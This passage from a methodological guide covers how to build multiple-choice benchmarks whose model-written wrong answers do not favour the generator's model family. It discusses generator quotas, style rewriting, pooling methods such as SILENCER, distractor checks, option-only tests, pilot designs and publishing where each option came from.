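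In the simple choice model, the quota makes the three families lose equally, but models from other families keep an advantage. Suppose the key has a pull of 1, the distractors have a pull of 0, and each distractor has an extra pull of 0.3 on relatives of its generator. A Llama model scores 40.2% if Llama wrote all three distractors and 44.8% if Llama, Qwen and Gemma wrote one each. Qwen and Gemma models also score 44.8% on these mixed items. A model from a fourth family scores 47.5%, and its 2.7-point lead is due only to who wrote the distractors.

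A builder who ranks six model families but needs only three distractors per item can rotate the generators so that each contributes to half the items in every subject. If all the generators for an item propose the same distractor, such as "Mercury", the builder should keep it, because the most obvious mistake is often the best distractor, and record all of them as its source. The generators then propose more candidates until the item has three distractors.

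The quota requires several generators and makes the test depend partly on the weakest one. It fails if reviewers reject one family's options far more often than the others' and replace them with another family's, so each rejected option needs a replacement from the same family.

### 4. Remove differences in style

If a person wrote the option "Venus" and a model wrote "Mercury, owing to its close proximity to the Sun", the simplest remedy is to cut every option to the name of a planet, because one word leaves little room for style.

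Longer options take more work to write. *BizCompass* requires parallel grammar and mutually exclusive options, and it forbids "all of the above" and "none of the above". The last rule is especially useful for comparing models, because "none of the above" can reverse their ranking. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters outscored a DeepSeek model on the ordinary version of a test. When "none of the above" was the correct answer in another version of the same questions, the Qwen model scored 3.2% and the DeepSeek model scored 68.6%.

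Builders can also match the distractors' style to that of the correct answers from the start. For *SUREON*, a test about surgical videos, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) collected the correct answers to other questions of the same type and showed them to three generator models as examples of how an answer should sound. They then drew the distractors at random from the generators' suggestions. They found that mixing generators left fewer clues than using one, because a trained model can learn to spot a single generator's recurring words and sentence patterns.

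The best-tested set of remedies is SILENCER, which Yuan and colleagues designed for tests that models write from start to finish. It has four parts:

- **Shared topics.** Each generator sees the topics that all the generators proposed before it writes its questions.
- **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
- **Label calibration.** Each generator sees the other models' answers and reasoning, then confirms or changes its key.
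- **Weighted pooling.** The final test draws more questions from generators whose tests agree with the rest.

The weights start equal and are recalculated until they stop changing. Each round finds every model's weighted average score across all the generators' tests, correlates the scores on each test with those averages, and sets the new weights in proportion to the correlations. If two generators had correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, the first would supply 60% of the questions and the second 40%.

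The table shows the average self-bias (a model's relative advantage on its own test) and the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on an existing one.

| Version | Self-bias, maths | Self-bias, language | Correlation, maths | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Cross-paraphrase only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
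| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Both, with shared topics | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| The same, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| The same, pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, the average correlation with existing tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. Yuan and colleagues treat the existing tests as human-made, but two of the three, MMLU-Pro (used for language) and HellaSwag (used for common sense), contain machine-written wrong answers. The correlation therefore measures agreement with established tests more than freedom from machine influence.

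Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of its effect is dilution. Yuan and colleagues used random sets of three to seven generators. With five, a model's own questions are a fifth of the pooled test, so a self-bias of 0.100 would shrink to 0.020 even if nothing else changed. The measured value was 0.022. Weighting made almost no difference with three generators (0.030 against 0.031). It is also risky because it reduces the share of any test whose results differ from the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

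Cross-paraphrase had a small effect on the maths and language tests and none on the common-sense tests. Label calibration raised the share of correct keys in the maths tests from 87.7% to only 89.2%, so it can't replace human checking. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Rewriting should cover the key and the distractors together, because rewriting only the distractors would make the key stand out. The rewriter also shouldn't know which option is the key, or it may word that one more carefully.

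If one model rewrites the whole test, every option takes on that model's style. In the choice model, this does no harm if the style makes all four options equally attractive to models from the same family, because only differences between options count. But the rewriting may also make the text easier for those models to understand. Yuan and colleagues found that models had a slight advantage on human-written questions they had reworded themselves. Assigning each item at random to a rewriter from one of several families is safer.

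Someone must then check that the meaning hasn't changed. Rewriting has failed if a simple classifier can still identify the key or the generators from the options' wording. Rewriting also can't remove shared beliefs, as the experiments on disguising a judge's own answers showed, so a Llama model that wrongly believes the answer is Mercury will choose it whatever style the option is written in.

### 5. Check that the distractors are wrong, plausible and similarly well known

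Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker, a tool that uses language models to check multiple-choice items for flaws, including violations of 19 rules from educational testing. It flagged 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items for implausible distractors, and 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items for having more than one correct answer.

One MMLU-Pro question asks how an atomic number changes when an element emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a machine-written distractor is "does not change". Models that choose the distractor lose marks for an answer that means the same as the key. Automatic filters can easily miss such cases. D-GEN's filter, for instance, checks only that the three distractors differ from one another and from the key.

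BenchMarker is useful for deciding which items to check first, but its results aren't final. On the writing rules, its best judge agreed with human annotators 81.5% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74.4% of the time. The judge also belongs to a model family and may make the same factual errors as the generator. A subject expert should therefore review every item, or at least every flagged item and a random sample of the others.

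The reviewer tries to defend each distractor as correct. If the stem of the planet item asked about the longest day, the reviewer could defend Mercury. The best repair is to change the stem to "turn once on its axis", which makes Mercury false and keeps it as a good distractor.

The city-name test by Song and Park helps find wrong keys. If several models still reject Venus when the alternatives are Lisbon, Oslo and Lima, the key or the stem is probably faulty. The test can't find false distractors, because it removes them.

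Few or no test-takers in the pilot will choose an implausible distractor. The usual rule, which flags options chosen by fewer than about 5% of test-takers, is a reasonable guide except on very easy items. Reviewers should apply it to models from several families together, because if only models from the generator's family avoid an option, the cause may be the family effect.

Distractors need a separate check for fame. If a question asks which dwarf planet rotates fastest, a model may choose Pluto over the key, Haumea, simply because Pluto appears in far more text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* used GPT-4o to write 20 wrong answers for each question, then applied a fixed rule to select three based on their Wikipedia page views.

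The strongest correlations in that study come from items in which every distractor was better known than the key. Every wrong answer to such an item is a better-known option, so those correlations are weak evidence of preference. The accuracy figures are more informative. On one set of questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when the key was the best-known option and 58.7% when it was the least known. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Llama 3 8B hardly changed (44.9% and 45.5%), perhaps because some famous distractors were easy to rule out.

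Fame can therefore change some models' scores by up to nine points without affecting others, which could look like a family effect if one generator prefers famous names. The builder can ask each generator for extra candidates and choose among them so that the key is the best-known option about as often as it would be by chance. Page views exist only for named things, so this doesn't work for numbers or whole sentences. They also aren't a reliable guide to how easy an item is for people. Zotos and colleagues found that a different measure, based on text collections, didn't consistently match which terms people recognise.

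### 6. Show models the options without the question

If models can pick the correct option without seeing the question, the options contain a clue. The builder should test for this using both relatives of each generator and unrelated models. On 1,000 four-option items, a model that only guesses should score between about 22% and 28%. If all the models beat chance, the item-writing is at fault. If the relatives beat chance by more than equally able unrelated models do, they may be recognising their family's style.

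A high score without the questions has other possible causes. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models on six published benchmarks and concluded that the main cause was contamination. When they trained a Llama 2 model on MMLU questions from 15 subjects, its accuracy without the questions rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. It is therefore best to run this check before publication, when no model can have memorised the items. Cao and colleagues left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question.

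Models can also infer the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* found that models given only the options often reasoned beyond simple clues. BenchMarker distinguishes inferring the question from taking a shortcut by having models guess the question as well as the answer. It counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models solved 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

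A model shown only the options Venus, Mercury, Neptune and Jupiter might guess that the question asks for the hottest planet and choose Venus. BenchMarker would count this as a shortcut, although the options have no stylistic flaw. Adding another planet known for an extreme wouldn't help much, and a benchmark builder could reasonably leave the item unchanged.

Untrained guessers miss some clues, so Perez and colleagues also trained models on the text of their items without the videos, and removed the questions that these models answered consistently. Together with the new distractors, this cut their training data from 176,600 items to about 76,000. A model trained on the smaller set gained 29.1 points from seeing the video, compared with 8.7 points for one trained on the original set. But removing items that a model can guess also selects items by a model's results, so it can penalise models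 from the same family as the guesser. Rewriting the options is better, and if items must be removed, the guessers should be models that are not being ranked.

### 7. Pilot the test for a family effect

The pilot compares how models from the distractor writer's family and models from other families respond when the distractors change but the stems stay the same (see "How to measure the family effect"). Before running it, the builder should write down how large an effect will trigger a rewrite, because it is tempting to accept whatever effect appears once the results are in.

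A sensible trigger is the smallest gap between models that the builder wants to treat as real, but the pilot must be large enough to measure it. With 1,000 stems and the standard error of 1.8 points from the earlier example, a trigger of 2 points would cause a needless rewrite about a quarter of the time when there is no effect. A trigger of 4 points would reduce that to 3%, but it would miss a true effect of 4 points in half of pilots. A trigger of 2 points becomes practical with around 6,700 stems, or fewer if several relatives and outsiders take part.

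Byun and Choi scored 21 models on MMLU with the original distractors and with D-GEN's. Their comparison is an example of a rough pilot, although they didn't look for a family effect. With the original distractors and five worked examples in the prompt, the four Llama 3 models scored 56% to 68%, and four models from the Gemma and Mistral families scored in the same range.

| Models | Original distractors | Llama-based distractors | Change |
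|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama 3 models | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.7 |
| Four Gemma and Mistral models | 61.5% | 56.3% | −5.2 |

The Llama models lost half a point less, but the losses of individual models ranged from about 3 to 6 points in both groups, so the difference means little. With a trigger of 2 points, it wouldn't lead to a rewrite. This comparison is weaker evidence than a proper pilot would give, because it has only one generator and some of the models may have seen the original MMLU options in training.

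If the effect passes the trigger, the builder should first check whether that generator wrote more false distractors than the others. If it didn't, the builder should replace its distractors throughout the test and run a new pilot on different stems. Replacing only the distractors that its relatives chose would bias the test in that family's favor, the reverse of what happens when questions are kept because a model got them wrong.

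### 8. Publish where every option came from

Outsiders can check for a family effect only if they know who wrote what. The builder should publish each generator's exact version, the full prompt, any model that rewrote or filtered the options, and the source of each option. For the planet item, the record might look like this:

| Option | Source | Also proposed by | Mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
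| Venus | Key, written by a person | | |
| Mercury | Llama generator | Qwen and Gemma generators | Confusing rotation with the time between sunrises |
| Neptune | Qwen generator | None | Confusing rotation with orbit |
| Jupiter | Gemma generator | None | Assuming that large planets turn slowly |

A record of each option's source takes almost no effort to keep while building the test, but is often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Publishing the items is riskier, because later models may train on them. A builder can hold back some items and publish only the sources of their options, listed by item number.

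The results should include scores that leave out each family's distractors in turn. If each item has a single generator, this means dropping that generator's items. In a pooled test, every family contributes to every item, so the builder instead removes one family's option from each item and runs all the models again. Chance accuracy rises from 25% to 33% for every model, so the builder should check whether that family's models gain more than others of similar ability. The record should be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat this calculation.

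### If the test is already finished

Many people who build or use a test can't change it, because others already rely on its scores. They can still find out which models wrote the options and mark models from the same families in the ranking. If records show which model wrote each item, they can also publish scores that exclude each model's items.

The best check is to have people write new distractors for a random sample of the stems, then test both versions on models from the same family as the one that wrote the original distractors and on models from other families. A sample of 1,000 stems would reliably detect an effect of about 5 points. Where the answers are short, asking the same questions without options takes less work, but it also changes the task.

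An expert should look for false distractors in the same sample. If there are many, the maintainers can drop the faulty items for every model and rescore the existing answers without rerunning the models. They shouldn't add or subtract a fixed number of points from the scores of models in the generator's family, because nobody has measured the effect well enough to justify a correction. Until someone measures it on that test, a small lead or deficit for those models is best reported as a tie.

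### What pooling cannot fix

Pooling evens out differences between model families but doesn't remove what they have in common. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* found that models from different families spread their choices over the options in very similar ways, and that people choose quite differently from the models. Zotos and colleagues cite a study that found similar uniformity across families in answers to open-ended questions, and point to the large overlap in the models' training text.

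A test whose distractors come from a pool of models can rank those models fairly but still compare them unfairly with people. Suppose many students believe that Jupiter rotates most slowly because it is the largest planet, but no model in the pool proposes Jupiter. Those students won't find their answer among the options, and some will pick Venus by elimination, which raises their scores even though they know no more about rotation. Mistakes that all the models share will always appear among the options, so the models score lower. A builder who wants to compare models with people should reserve at least one distractor in each item for a recorded human mistake.
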